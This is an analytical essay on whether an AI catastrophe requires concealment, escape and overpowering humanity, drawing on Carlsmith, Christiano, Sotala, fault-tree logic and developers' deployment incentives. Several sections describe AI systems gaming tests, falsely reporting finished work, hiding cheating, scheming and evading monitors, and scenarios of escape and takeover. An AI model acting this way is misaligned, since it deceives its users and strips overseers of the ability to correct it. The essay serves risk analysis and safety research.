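# Are concealment, escape and overpowering humanity necessary for an AI catastrophe?

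## The takeover chain and what makes a link necessary

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which AI causes deaths on a mass scale, permanently deprives nearly all people of a say in their collective future, or ends the human species. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have voiced serious concern about the worst of these outcomes, as Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a paper otherwise sceptical of the leading argument for the risk. People who imagine how a catastrophe would happen tend to picture a machine that hides its goals, escapes and overpowers humanity. Which of these steps a catastrophe requires is a separate question.

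In one version of the takeover chain, a company trains an AI system to run its research. During training, the system picks up an aim that nobody intended, and it is clever enough to realize that its developers would retrain it if they found out. So it hides the aim, passes every safety test and does excellent work. Soon the company relies on it to design its successors, which are even cleverer and share the aim. A copy then escapes onto rented servers that the company doesn't know about. It secretly builds up resources by earning money under false names and breaking into other computers. When it judges that it can win, it attacks humanity and takes control from any survivors.

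Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, calls a story of this kind "the classic takeover" and complains that most discussion of the risk focuses on it. The story has three links, which together form the takeover chain. Concealment means the AI deliberately hides its aims or actions from the people overseeing it. Escape means it comes to run or act somewhere its developer has not authorised and cannot stop it. Overpowering means it defeats whatever resistance people put up.

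Two reassuring arguments assume that every link in the takeover chain is necessary. A critic can argue that catastrophe is unlikely because three difficult things must all succeed, and an engineer can argue that breaking any one link makes everybody safe. Both arguments fail if a catastrophe can happen without the missing link. Sotala (2016) responded to the critic in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* by arguing that there are several pathways, each of which could be sufficient by itself, and that engineers therefore have to block all of them.

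### Six premises and no chain

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is probably the most careful written case for worry. Carlsmith wrote the long report while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy, posted it as a preprint in June 2022, and last revised it in August 2024. It relies on four terms.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, because of a fault in its objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned, since it was trying to do what its owners wanted. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

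Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep influence because influence helps with other aims. A misaligned system need not do it. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, wrongly supplies only one of two towns. The other town may suffer badly, but the system is not hacking into extra computers to do its job better, or fighting off the engineers who come to fix it, so the harm stays within the power it already had. He worries about systems that would do such things, and he expects many misaligned planners to do them by default, since money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal. (Thorstad disputes the step from "would help" to "will pursue at any cost". Money would help him with many of his goals too, and he does not rob banks.)

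A system is deployed when it leaves the laboratory for a position of real influence, even if it only gives advice that people follow. Correction happens when people notice harmful behaviour and stop, repair or withdraw the system in time. This can be easy, as when a lab sees its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

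Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, with 2070 as the deadline. The short labels are Thorstad's.

1. (Possibility) It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans using a model of the world; and that model is good enough to show them what gaining power over people would achieve.
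2. (Incentives) There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. (Alignment Difficulty) It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would, but that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway".
4. (Power-Seeking) Some deployed systems do meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, because of problems with their objectives. High impact here means, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
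5. (Disempowerment) Some of this power-seeking grows, "in aggregate", until it has permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity.
6. (Catastrophe) That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

None of the premises requires a system to lie, break out or attack anyone. Premise 3 comes closest to concealment, because a system might look attractive by fooling its testers, a possibility Carlsmith takes seriously. But he also describes developers who overestimate their control of a very profitable system, and developers under competitive pressure who knowingly deploy one that may be misaligned. Premise 4 concerns deployed systems, most of which people put to work on purpose. Carlsmith also allows for "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of training before anyone launches it, but he does not expect this to be the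 main case. Premise 5 specifies a result but no method, and the words "in aggregate" mean that many systems could produce that result together without any of them being dominant. Carlsmith thinks misaligned systems might at some stage operate openly with some human support, and that their main route to power could be peaceful, such as selling things people want.

The three links do appear in his report, in a list of seventeen examples of what power-seeking might look like. The list includes breaking out of a contained environment, misleading humans and directly overpowering them, along with less dramatic ones such as increasing human reliance on AI.

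The links may still be necessary even though the premises leave them out. To get from premise 4 to premise 5, people must suffer damage on the scale of about six Hurricane Katrinas and still fail to stop it, and perhaps the only believable explanation of that failure involves deception or force. The wording of the premises shows only that the links come from the story, so anyone who thinks they are necessary needs to argue for that separately.

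Other statements of the case support this. Thorstad, who calls Carlsmith's version a leading formulation, lists ways to reject it: deny that the technology is feasible, question what "disempowerment" means, deny that a future without humanity would be so bad, or dispute that misaligned systems would seek that much power. He does not list denying that an AI could hide or escape. *AI Survival Stories* uses only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Carlsmith does not claim that his six premises are necessary either. He assigns each a probability, multiplies them, and treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, somebody might build the dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive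 to do so.

### Necessary to what?

A step can be necessary to one route to an outcome without being necessary to the outcome itself. The train from London to Paris has to go through the Channel Tunnel, for example, but people can also get to Paris by plane. It is easy to confuse these two kinds of claim when arguing about AI risk. Someone describes one way a catastrophe could happen, observes that it couldn't happen that way without a certain step, and concludes that there is no danger without that step.

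A route here is a full set of conditions that together would bring about a catastrophe, and a condition is strictly necessary if every possible route includes it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) breaks catastrophe after a very fast rise in machine intelligence (a fast takeoff) into six conditions that must all hold, leading from superintelligence through knowledge and control to world-shaping impact. It also describes two pathways that join this chain at later stages, one through knowledge and control and the other through control alone. In this account, superintelligence is necessary for the fast-takeoff route but plays no part in the other two, so it is not strictly necessary for catastrophe.

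Necessity also varies in strength. A condition is logically necessary if a catastrophe without it would be a contradiction. Failed correction is close to this, since there would be no catastrophe if people had noticed the harm and stopped it in time. A condition is practically necessary if one can describe a catastrophe without it, but no such catastrophe would happen given how people and institutions behave. A single coherent story of a catastrophe without the condition refutes a claim of logical necessity, but it does very little against a claim of practical necessity. Arguing against that claim requires evidence about how companies, governments and users behave.

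There is little reason to think that concealment, escape or overpowering humanity is logically necessary. An AI could conceivably announce its intentions to a world too divided to respond. Whether these links are necessary in practice is more worth debating, and the answer can change over time. Sotala observes that the level of skill with biological weapons that makes an AI dangerous depends on how good the world's defences are. Carlsmith expects automated factories, laboratories and weapons to be much easier for an AI to take over than ones that need human operators, and he expects there to be more automated ones by the time the systems he worries about exist. A link that is necessary in practice today might therefore no longer be necessary after another decade of automation.

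### AND and OR

Engineers who study nuclear plants and other hazardous systems use diagrams called fault trees to show how causes combine to produce a failure. The failure goes at the top, its possible causes branch out below, and gates join them. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) gives the rules for the two basic gates. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if all its inputs have failed, while an OR gate needs just one failed input.

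Take a basement with a pump. It floods if rain gets in and the pump stops, and the pump stops if the power fails or the motor jams:

flood = rain AND (power cut OR jammed motor)

Two combinations of events are just enough to flood the basement: rain with a power cut, and rain with a jammed motor. None of these events is enough alone. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) defines such a combination as a minimal cut set, meaning a set of basic events that causes the top event when no smaller part of the set does. Here, each minimal cut set is a route. Rain is strictly necessary because it belongs to both routes. A power cut is not, because it belongs to only one, even if it caused last winter's flood.

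An event is strictly necessary if the top event does not happen even when every other basic event on the tree does. The basement still floods when the power stays on and everything else goes wrong, so the power failure is not strictly necessary, but rain is, because the basement does not flood without it. In symbols, x is strictly necessary exactly when Φ(B without x) = 0, where B is the set of all basic events and Φ(C) = 1 means that the events in C bring about the top event. Checking this one case is enough because a standard fault tree contains no NOT gates, so an extra failure never prevents the top event.

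A stopped pump is necessary, even though no particular way of stopping it is. Most of the disagreement over the takeover chain involves this distinction between a necessary condition and the different ways of meeting it.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree for AI. Its subject is a "seed" AI that improves itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than humans in all respects. Six conditions must all hold near the top:

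- superintelligence by this path is possible;
- somebody creates the seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Escape is not necessary in this model, although failed containment is one link in what looks like a long AND chain. Containment of a superintelligence fails, on Barrett and Baum's account, if the AI escapes *or* if its developers never contained it, perhaps because they could not, thought containment would not work, or wanted the AI to gain the upper hand. (Barrett and Baum describe the gate above this one inconsistently, joining failed limits on self-improvement to failed containment of the finished superintelligence first with "or" and then with "and". Escape is replaceable on either reading.) Concealment is not one of the six conditions and appears lower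 in the tree, as one trick an AI might use to get past its guards.

Sometimes it is unclear which gate belongs in the diagram. Barrett and Baum could not tell whether one of several measures meant to keep an AI's goals safe was enough or all were needed, so they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?" and suggested putting a probability on each reading. The takeover chain could use the same device. We don't know whether a company's tolerance of a system it knows to be misaligned can substitute for concealment, and more precise estimates of how well AI systems lie won't settle this, because the uncertainty is about which gate to use.

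The AND and OR gates also set bounds on a disaster's probability. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the EA Forum, an online forum much used by people who work on these risks, explains that a disaster that needs all of several conditions is at most as probable as the least probable of them. If any one condition is enough, the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them. Actual disasters tend to mix the two forms, as in (C1 AND C2) OR C3. Multiplying factors together therefore assumes that each one is necessary, even if the person doing it doesn't intend that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that a risk score that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and so on is zero whenever any factor is zero, and that this restriction needs a justification specific to the pathway. An AI with no autonomy would score zero on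 such a formula, but it could still give a malicious user a great deal of help.

### Three endpoints

A tree also needs a definite event at the top, and "catastrophe" covers at least three: mass casualties, extinction, and permanent disempowerment, in which nearly all humans lose the ability to steer their collective future. Sienicki and Sienicki replace mass casualties with irreversible collapse of civilisation, and insist that evidence for one endpoint does not establish another.

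Of the possible catastrophes, mass casualties require the least capability from an AI. Sotala distinguishes a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, from a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for enough technological and other advantage to achieve complete world domination. Sotala counts ten million or more deaths as catastrophic. An AI could kill that many people and still be defeated and eliminated within a month.

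Extinction requires much more. People live scattered across the planet and do not all depend on the same infrastructure, so, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue, a process that wrecks every major institution still needs some further mechanism to reach the survivors. Disempowerment requires no deaths, and the population could be large, healthy and rich. But it must be permanent, meaning that people have no realistic way to regain influence. Showing that it is permanent takes quite different evidence from showing how many people would die.

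The choice of endpoint can change the whole tree. Barrett and Baum assume for their model, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not in itself catastrophic. To cause a catastrophe in their model, an AI must therefore gain a decisive advantage and then do something terrible with it. Carlsmith thinks permanent, unintended disempowerment is very probably a catastrophe in itself, whether or not the AI goes on to harm anyone. If an AI gains a decisive advantage against human wishes and never gives it up, the part of Barrett and Baum's tree about using that advantage therefore matters much less on his view. Whether overpowering humanity is necessary can't be settled without specifying the endpoint.

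### What work does the link do?

The stopped pump suggests how to test a link. First ask what the link contributes to the familiar story, and then whether anything else could contribute the same. Concealment prevents correction, because people do not fix a fault they have not found. Escape gives the AI access to resources that its developer would have withheld. Overpowering deals with resistance. Anything other than the link that does its work in another route is a substitute condition. Taking misalignment as given, the chain then becomes a small tree:

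catastrophe = misalignment AND (concealment OR another reason correction fails) AND (escape OR another source of access) AND (overpowering OR another reason resistance fails)

Three OR gates with two inputs each give eight routes, one of which is the familiar story of concealment, escape and overpowering humanity. The other inputs are candidate alternatives to those links. People might know that a system is misaligned and keep using it because their rivals do. They might knowingly give it the power to act or decide, so that it has nothing to escape from. They might have become so dependent on it that they never resist. If one of these alternatives turns out never to occur in practice, its gate has only one working input, and the familiar link at that gate is necessary.

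In Sotala's own scenarios, some links occur without others. In his "gradual takeover", corporations, governments and individuals knowingly accept the risk of handing functions over to AI systems because they benefit from doing so, until the systems make all the decisions. The systems never escape or attack, and the risk, at least, is not concealed. In "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems escape and turn on humanity early, each fearing that a rival will otherwise act first. They cause mass casualties but are contained before they can take over. In a third scenario, Google follows an AI adviser's strategy until no one can check the company's power, while the adviser remains officially confined. These scenarios are only a few sentences each, but they are coherent enough to show that the full chain isn't logically necessary. They don't settle whether it is necessary in practice.

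The test can go wrong when a link does more than one job and a proposed substitute does only some of them. Escape gives the AI resources and also prevents people from turning it off. An AI with full permission to manage a company's accounts has the resources, but its owners can still turn it off. Granted authority therefore replaces only the first job of escape, unless something else keeps the owners from acting. Concealment also does two jobs in the familiar story, first getting the system through its safety tests and later hiding its preparations.

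A route that replaces one link may still rely on another. Google's adviser never needed to escape, because people followed its advice. But in Sotala's telling it also writes hard-to-understand code that quietly sabotages other people's AI projects, so the route still involves concealment. And if people gave an AI authority only because it had lied to them about its aims, then that route doesn't need escape but does need concealment. Anyone who claims that a link is unnecessary therefore has to describe the rest of the route, so that readers can see what it depends on.

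## Must a misaligned AI conceal its misalignment?

The usual argument that concealment is necessary starts from correction. If a misaligned AI hid nothing, people would see what was wrong and fix it, so only an AI that hides its misalignment could get as far as causing a catastrophe. The argument has three premises:

1. (Showing) A misaligned AI that hides nothing will misbehave openly while people can still stop it.
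2. (Noticing) People will recognise this behaviour as misalignment.
3. (Correcting) Having recognised it, they will repair or withdraw the system in time.

All three have some merit. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to get caught more often, because an AI needs a good grasp of strategy to predict which misbehaviour people will detect. He calls the resulting incidents "warning shots". He also quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a genuine problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't keep building systems that fail in the same horrible way.

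Another reason to expect companies to correct misaligned AI is that harmful products lose them money. A company can't sell many cleaning robots if they sometimes kill the customer's cat. Carlsmith notes that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that some AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a test of their hacking skills, well outside their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access and set up real-time monitoring, and could resume most of its testing by the start of October. These changes to the tests and the security around them made it harder for the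 agents to misbehave, but did not alter whatever had made them do it.

The last two premises are less certain than these examples suggest. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from AISI, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. Carlsmith cautions against relying on warning shots, partly because recognising a problem is different from solving it. For instance, if developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. People may also recognise misalignment and decide to tolerate it.

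The first premise has a different weakness. An AI can hide nothing and still give people nothing to see.

### The one per cent estimate

If an AI catastrophe required concealment, and concealment were very improbable, there would be little to worry about. David Wheaton (2023) argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that one kind of concealment, deceptive alignment, is very improbable. By his definition, a deceptively aligned model has the wrong goal, realises that it is in training, and cooperates so that it can later escape oversight and pursue that goal.

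For this to happen, the model has to acquire a long-term goal of its own, and an understanding of its situation, before training gives it the goal its developers intend. Wheaton thinks this order of events is very unlikely. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text before they train it to be an assistant, so it already has concepts like following instructions and behaving ethically, and further training only has to direct it towards them. Long-term goals should take much longer to appear, because each training step adjusts the model to do better on the current examples, and planning beyond those examples doesn't help with that.

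Wheaton argues that deceptive alignment is rare. He does not claim that catastrophe requires it, but he writes that many scenarios rely heavily on it and that people should therefore lower their estimates of the risk. His argument excludes what he calls direct reward optimizers, models that manipulate people because manipulation earns a higher score in training, and he lists them among the remaining dangers. In a reply to a reader, he called them a much more plausible source of risk than deceptive alignment, though he said he had thought about them far less.

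A direct reward optimizer may well deceive people, so it isn't an example of misalignment without concealment. But it has no plan to wait for a chance to defect, so we can learn very little about how dangerous it is from an estimate of how often such plans arise.

### Hiding a fault and failing to see one

Concealment is something an AI does on purpose. Non-recognition is a condition that people are in: the system is misaligned and they don't know it. Concealment is one cause of non-recognition, but any other cause would block correction just as well. This part of the tree therefore has an extra layer:

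correction fails = (people don't recognise the fault) OR (people recognise it but don't fix it in time)

people don't recognise the fault = (the AI conceals it) OR (it doesn't show up in testing) OR (people can't judge what the AI is doing)

Apparent concealment can arise without any intention to hide, as in an experiment that Carlsmith mentions in a footnote. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. His program measured each mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there, so they survived and kept replicating quickly everywhere else. Ofria then randomised the test environment to make it harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly only some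 of the time, so some of them passed the test by luck.

These organisms had no aims to hide. Ofria's test deleted those whose fast replication it detected and left those whose fast replication it missed. Developers who retrain a model every time they catch it misbehaving might likewise remove only the misbehavior they can detect, without meaning to. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, imagines an AI system that breaks a server and gets a low score for it. The system might learn not to do strange things to servers, or it might learn that if it does something strange, it must make sure no human ever marks it down. He thinks it is very unclear which lesson training would teach.

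So a route to catastrophe can begin without concealment, and the corrections meant to keep people safe can then lead the AI to conceal its misalignment. This supports the view that concealment matters in practice, but it also means that nobody can rule out a catastrophe just by showing that today's systems aren't hiding anything.

### Passing every test honestly

A system can pass its safety tests without trying to deceive anyone. Carlsmith uses "bad inputs" for situations in which a system would seek power in ways its developers didn't intend. Testers may catch the problem if they try one of these inputs, but they can't try everything, especially if the world is changing quickly, nobody understands how the system works inside, and it keeps learning after launch. The system may therefore first encounter a bad input, and behave badly, only after deployment.

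Carlsmith compares this to breeding chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans. Scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines and military strategies. The chimps cooperate because that is the best way to get the rewards. But as more people around the world call on their help, some of the chimps end up in positions where they could get more food and entertainment by taking power. They needn't have planned this, or lied about it, in the laboratory.

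This case is easy to miss because people use "schemer" in two senses. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* separates them. A training-time schemer games its training in order to gain power later. A behavioural schemer is any AI that at some point takes substantial action to gain long-term power over its developers. The chimps could become behavioural schemers without having been training-time schemers. Wheaton's estimate covers only training-time schemers.

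Someone who thinks concealment is necessary could reasonably reply that even if a system passes its tests by honestly behaving well, people can see its later bad behaviour and step in. This is probably right for a single system. Christiano agrees that one badly behaved AI would not generally be a problem in a world full of other AIs that would oppose or report it.

He worries about a large number of systems failing together. Suppose each system behaves well because people would otherwise take back control. If people then become less able to respond, perhaps because of a war, all the systems lose that restraint at once. As the first few misbehave, others have more reason to expect that joining in will work.

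It is hard to say whether these systems were concealing anything beforehand. A shop assistant who would steal if the cameras broke may never have claimed to be honest, or even thought about stealing. But one who is waiting for a chance to steal when the cameras break is hiding something. Until the cameras break, both behave the same way, so an employer who watches only their behaviour can't tell them apart.

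The first premise is therefore false as a general rule, since a misaligned AI can reach a position of influence without either showing or hiding its misalignment. It's less clear that it could then cause a catastrophe without hiding anything. Once an AI is actively seeking power against people's wishes, secrecy helps it in nearly every situation, so concealment is likely at that stage. But an AI could do without concealment if it were already strong enough, or if enough AIs acted at once.

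### Judging by results

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a world where people can't tell whether their machines are working for them. "Outer" means that the fault lies in what people train the systems to do. The systems all keep trying to make things look good to the people who check on them, and none secretly picks up a different goal. Christiano did not intend the story as a forecast, and he made alignment somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected.

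The story begins with an economic boom. AI systems run factories, write code, choose investments and design military drones, and at first people understand it all. Then the designs become too complicated for anyone to explain why one robot is better than another, so people judge by results. Their account balances rise, customers like the products, and American cities stay safe in elaborate war games.

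Some of the results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt its communications so that everything looks fine. People discover and stop these frauds. They penalise any success that later proves fake, and they add satellites, extra cameras and auditors to check the existing ones. This works because the systems learn to avoid anything people would eventually recognise as fraud.

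But the safeguards also become too complicated to understand, since AI systems increasingly build and run them. People can only find out whether a factory is making widgets or weapons by asking another AI. They train watchdog systems to warn them of danger, but a system trained to find frightening stories always finds one, and eventually nobody can tell the real warnings from the false ones. Ordinary AI auditors report no problem, while more sceptical ones always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way that people would understand. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of robots and components whose purpose they can't work out.

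Eventually the systems for detecting problems fail, and the failure doesn't appear in any report. Machines tamper with some sensors and destroy others. They seize the data centres and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

This story certainly includes concealment. The factory that fakes its revenue hides a misaligned action from its overseers, and so do the machines that corrupt the sensors. But the early frauds fail, and the machines corrupt the sensors only at the very end. In between, people lose the ability to correct their machines while the machines conceal very little. Everybody knows that the systems aim at good reports, because people trained them to, and critics complain openly about where this might lead. People don't know how the systems would act in a crisis, but not because the machines are hiding it.

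Christiano adds that the ending doesn't really surprise the experts, and that there is no sudden event they could have avoided by knowing about it. This suggests that the point of no return comes well before the sensors fail. If so, the final deception is part of the catastrophe and doesn't explain why people failed to prevent it.

The story can also support the opposite reading, that concealment is necessary but comes late. Christiano says that if the takeover were going to show up on camera, the forecasts would have predicted it and people would have avoided it. In that case, people can still prevent some disasters until the very end, and the machines succeed only because they blind the cameras.

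Two of his variations make this less convincing as a general conclusion. In one, each system cares about its own training score, so it only has to seize the computers it runs on, and there is no need to corrupt every sensor at once. In the other, society is less competent. AI systems commit fraud and steal from people everywhere, while people shout at each other and the institutions that should fix things collapse. The misbehaviour there is obvious throughout. (A third variation goes the other way. The systems have some unrelated goal and do well in training in order to gain power later, so they conceal their aims from the start. These systems don't need to corrupt any sensors at the end, only to make sure that people can't take back what they control.)

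The story's plausibility depends a lot on speed. Christiano centres his story on a transition of about three years, which feels a bit fast to him. He thinks a slower change would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

The first step, at least, is realistic. As Christiano observes, most people already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works, though somebody does. He expects that as fewer people understand a field, developers will rely more on training AI systems according to how their decisions turn out. That would reward whatever produces good-looking outcomes, including deception that nobody planned. His earlier essay *What failure looks like* describes human reasoning gradually losing out to manipulation and deception that keep improving by trial and error. Like Ofria's organisms, such methods can spread because they work, even if no AI set out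 to mislead people.

### Looking successful

Some AI systems already make their work look better than it is. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models on long, difficult tasks. He found that they often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, and sometimes cheated without disclosing it.

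One agent ran a script to set up some new computers, saw error messages showing that the script had failed, and reported that the job was done. Another had to change how a program worked throughout. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the program behaved as before and still passed the existing tests. A third merged several attempts at a problem and didn't point out that one of them was blatantly cheating. On some kinds of task, Greenblatt saw cheating well over half the time. But his use of the models was unusual because he was pushing them to their limits on work that is hard to check. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see less of this.

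He calls the underlying tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that an AI tries to appear to have performed well, possibly sacrificing its other objectives. He mainly attributes it to poor grading in training. If graders can't easily check a task, a model that skips the hard part without saying so may score better than one that tries it and visibly fails.

Greenblatt suspects that the models have a jumble of habits and drives that happened to do well in training. He does not conclude that they have coherent misaligned goals or are sabotaging his work, and he admits that in many of his examples the model may not have been capable enough. He also has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct, clear and obviously intentional way. When he asks whether they completed all the instructions, they typically say at once that they didn't.

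Whether this is concealment depends on how broadly the word is defined. An agent that sees an error message and reports success has left out something important, but if it admits the error as soon as anybody asks, it is hardly trying to hide it. If every misleading report counts as concealment, it's much more plausible that catastrophe requires concealment, but this isn't reassuring, because existing models already give misleading reports. If only deliberate hiding counts, most of Greenblatt's examples probably don't qualify.

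They are also evidence about the third premise, because Greenblatt knew what was wrong and still had trouble fixing it. He told the model to be thorough, gave it a checklist, had a second AI review the work, and didn't let the model exit until it stated that it had finished everything. The model invented excuses, such as nonexistent time limits, and sometimes falsely stated that it had finished. It often partly fooled the reviewers. Where the problems were worst, measures he tailored to them solved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of another.

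A developer can do more than a user by changing the training. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones, and about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar misalignment would persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about what counts as good work.

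Research on AI safety includes many such tasks, so apparent-success-seeking could lead to catastrophe indirectly. Alex Mallen's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), also from Redwood Research, describes developers who hand their safety research over to AI systems and get back "Potemkin work", which looks excellent but isn't. The developers become falsely confident in their plans and may go on to build a far more capable system that is misaligned. They could misjudge that system even if it hid nothing, because the research they relied on was already bad.

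An appendix to Greenblatt's post, written mostly by Mallen, describes a more direct route. Companies are likely to start training their models on real use, partly to fix the faults customers complain about. Real tasks are longer and have larger effects, so the models may learn to pursue apparent success over longer periods, including by making sure nobody ever discovers that they cheated. For a sufficiently capable AI, the most reliable way to get high scores may eventually be to take control of the system that assigns them and keep people from interfering.

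The appendix speculates about systems much more capable than the ones Greenblatt used. Its scenario also involves concealment, since the model learns to hide its cheating. But the concealment develops from a fault that people had already seen in a milder form, and the scenario doesn't require an AI that has been secretly planning to take over since training.

Greenblatt also worries about that kind of AI, but mostly at a later stage. He uses the name "Slopolis" for a future in which even very capable AIs produce poor work that looks good, and "Lurkville" for one in which AIs scheme undetected. He thinks Slopolis is more likely than Lurkville to describe the period when AI research first becomes fully automated. He would worry much more about Lurkville if models came to reason or store memories in forms that people can't read, which he considers likely to happen before AI research is fully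 automated.

Mallen agrees that people will probably notice this sort of misalignment at first. An AI that cares only about its score on the current task can't wait for a better opportunity, and it has little reason to mind if somebody catches it next month. It would even report another AI's cheating if that earned it a higher score. In these ways it is safer than an AI with a secret long-term plan. But he thinks the misbehaviour may never look bad enough to make developers stop, so much of the risk comes from situations where they already have some idea that their AIs are misaligned.

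## Would people keep using an AI they know is misaligned?

If people keep using an AI system after finding out that it is misaligned, the system has no need to hide its misalignment. Tolerance would then have the same effect as concealment in the takeover chain, because people fail to correct the fault whether they never see it or see it and leave it alone. Carlsmith spends a good part of his report asking why anyone would do something that seems so foolish.

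That depends largely on how much they know about the misalignment. Almost nobody would launch a system that they expected to attack them soon. Carlsmith also doesn't think people will launch one that keeps misunderstanding what they want, since it would be no use to them. But he finds it plausible that at some point practically every reasonably careful developer will know that some very capable systems would seek power in circumstances that could well arise, and that people will use those systems anyway.

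### The developer's decision

Carlsmith divides the decision to deploy a system into what the developer believes about it and what the developer stands to gain or lose. The beliefs depend on how hard the developer has looked for faults, how closely real use resembles the tests, and whether the system is deceiving its testers. The reasons to deploy include profit, power, prestige, the thrill of discovery, and the hope of curing a disease or deploying before somebody else does. The reasons not to include lawsuits, regulation, a ruined reputation and concern for other people. Some of the benefits don't require the system to be aligned, since a company might profit from a misaligned one for a while before anything goes wrong, and it may expect to contain the problems that follow.

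Carlsmith puts no numbers on this, but an invented example shows how the parts interact. Suppose that using a suspect system for another year gains its developer 10, counted in millions of dollars, and adds a 1% chance that the developer suffers a loss of L. The expected loss is 1% of L, so withdrawing the system pays only if

0.01 × L > 10, which means L > 1,000.

Now suppose that withdrawal also costs the developer 20 in lost position, because its customers move to a rival and don't come back. Withdrawing now means giving up 30 altogether:

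0.01 × L > 10 + 20, which means L > 3,000.

More generally, withdrawing the AI is worthwhile when p × L > g + c, where p is how much withdrawal would reduce the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss if one happens, g is the gain from continued use, and c is any further loss from withdrawing.

Boeing's direct losses from the 737 MAX crashes were about 20,000 in these units, far above either threshold. A developer that put the chance of losing that much at 1% would expect to lose 200 by continuing, and would withdraw. If it put the chance at 0.1%, it would expect to lose 20 and would carry on. So a modest disagreement about the evidence can reverse the decision, and a developer that wants to continue has a motive to believe the lower figure. The 737 MAX kept flying after the first crash, in October 2018, until regulators grounded it after the second, in March 2019.

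### When the loss is ruin

A company can't lose more money than it has. If the developer in the example is worth 2,000, then L can't exceed 2,000 in financial terms, which is below the threshold of 3,000. Its shareholders therefore do better by taking the risk, however bad the disaster would be for everyone else.

The people who run the company have more to lose than its shares, though. An AI catastrophe could kill them and their families, or leave them as powerless as everybody else. If they count that as a loss of 100,000, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of 1,000, against 30 for withdrawing. Even at a risk of 0.1%, the expected loss is 100, so they should still withdraw. This is a strong reason to doubt that developers would tolerate misalignment all the way to a catastrophe, even if they are entirely selfish. Carlsmith similarly argues that everyone involved in creating an engineered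 doomsday virus has a strong incentive to make sure that nobody releases it.

But he doesn't think self-preservation is enough. Many people have risked their lives for power, national victory, an ideology or even a scientific discovery. In a war or a bad enough race, he expects some developers may knowingly accept a real, though probably not overwhelming, risk of their own death or disempowerment.

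Rivals also weaken the motive to withdraw, because p includes only the risk that withdrawal would remove. If a competitor is about to launch an equally dangerous system and would pick up the developer's customers, withdrawing might reduce the chance of disaster by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Even with L at 100,000, that reduction is worth 10 to the people in charge, and they would lose 30 by withdrawing. Even if the technology terrified them, they would have no selfish reason to stop using it alone, though they would have an excellent reason to want an agreement under which everybody stopped.

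### Bystanders, rivals and numbers

L also leaves out the harm to most of the people a disaster would hurt. If the developer stands to lose 500 and the rest of the world 1,000,000, a 1% risk means an expected loss of 5 for the developer and 10,000 for everyone else. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitters. He sees an important difference in that climate change does little harm to an individual emitter, and does it late, whereas an AI disaster could hit its developer immediately. But one more deployment may add very little to the total risk, just as one more power station adds little to the warming.

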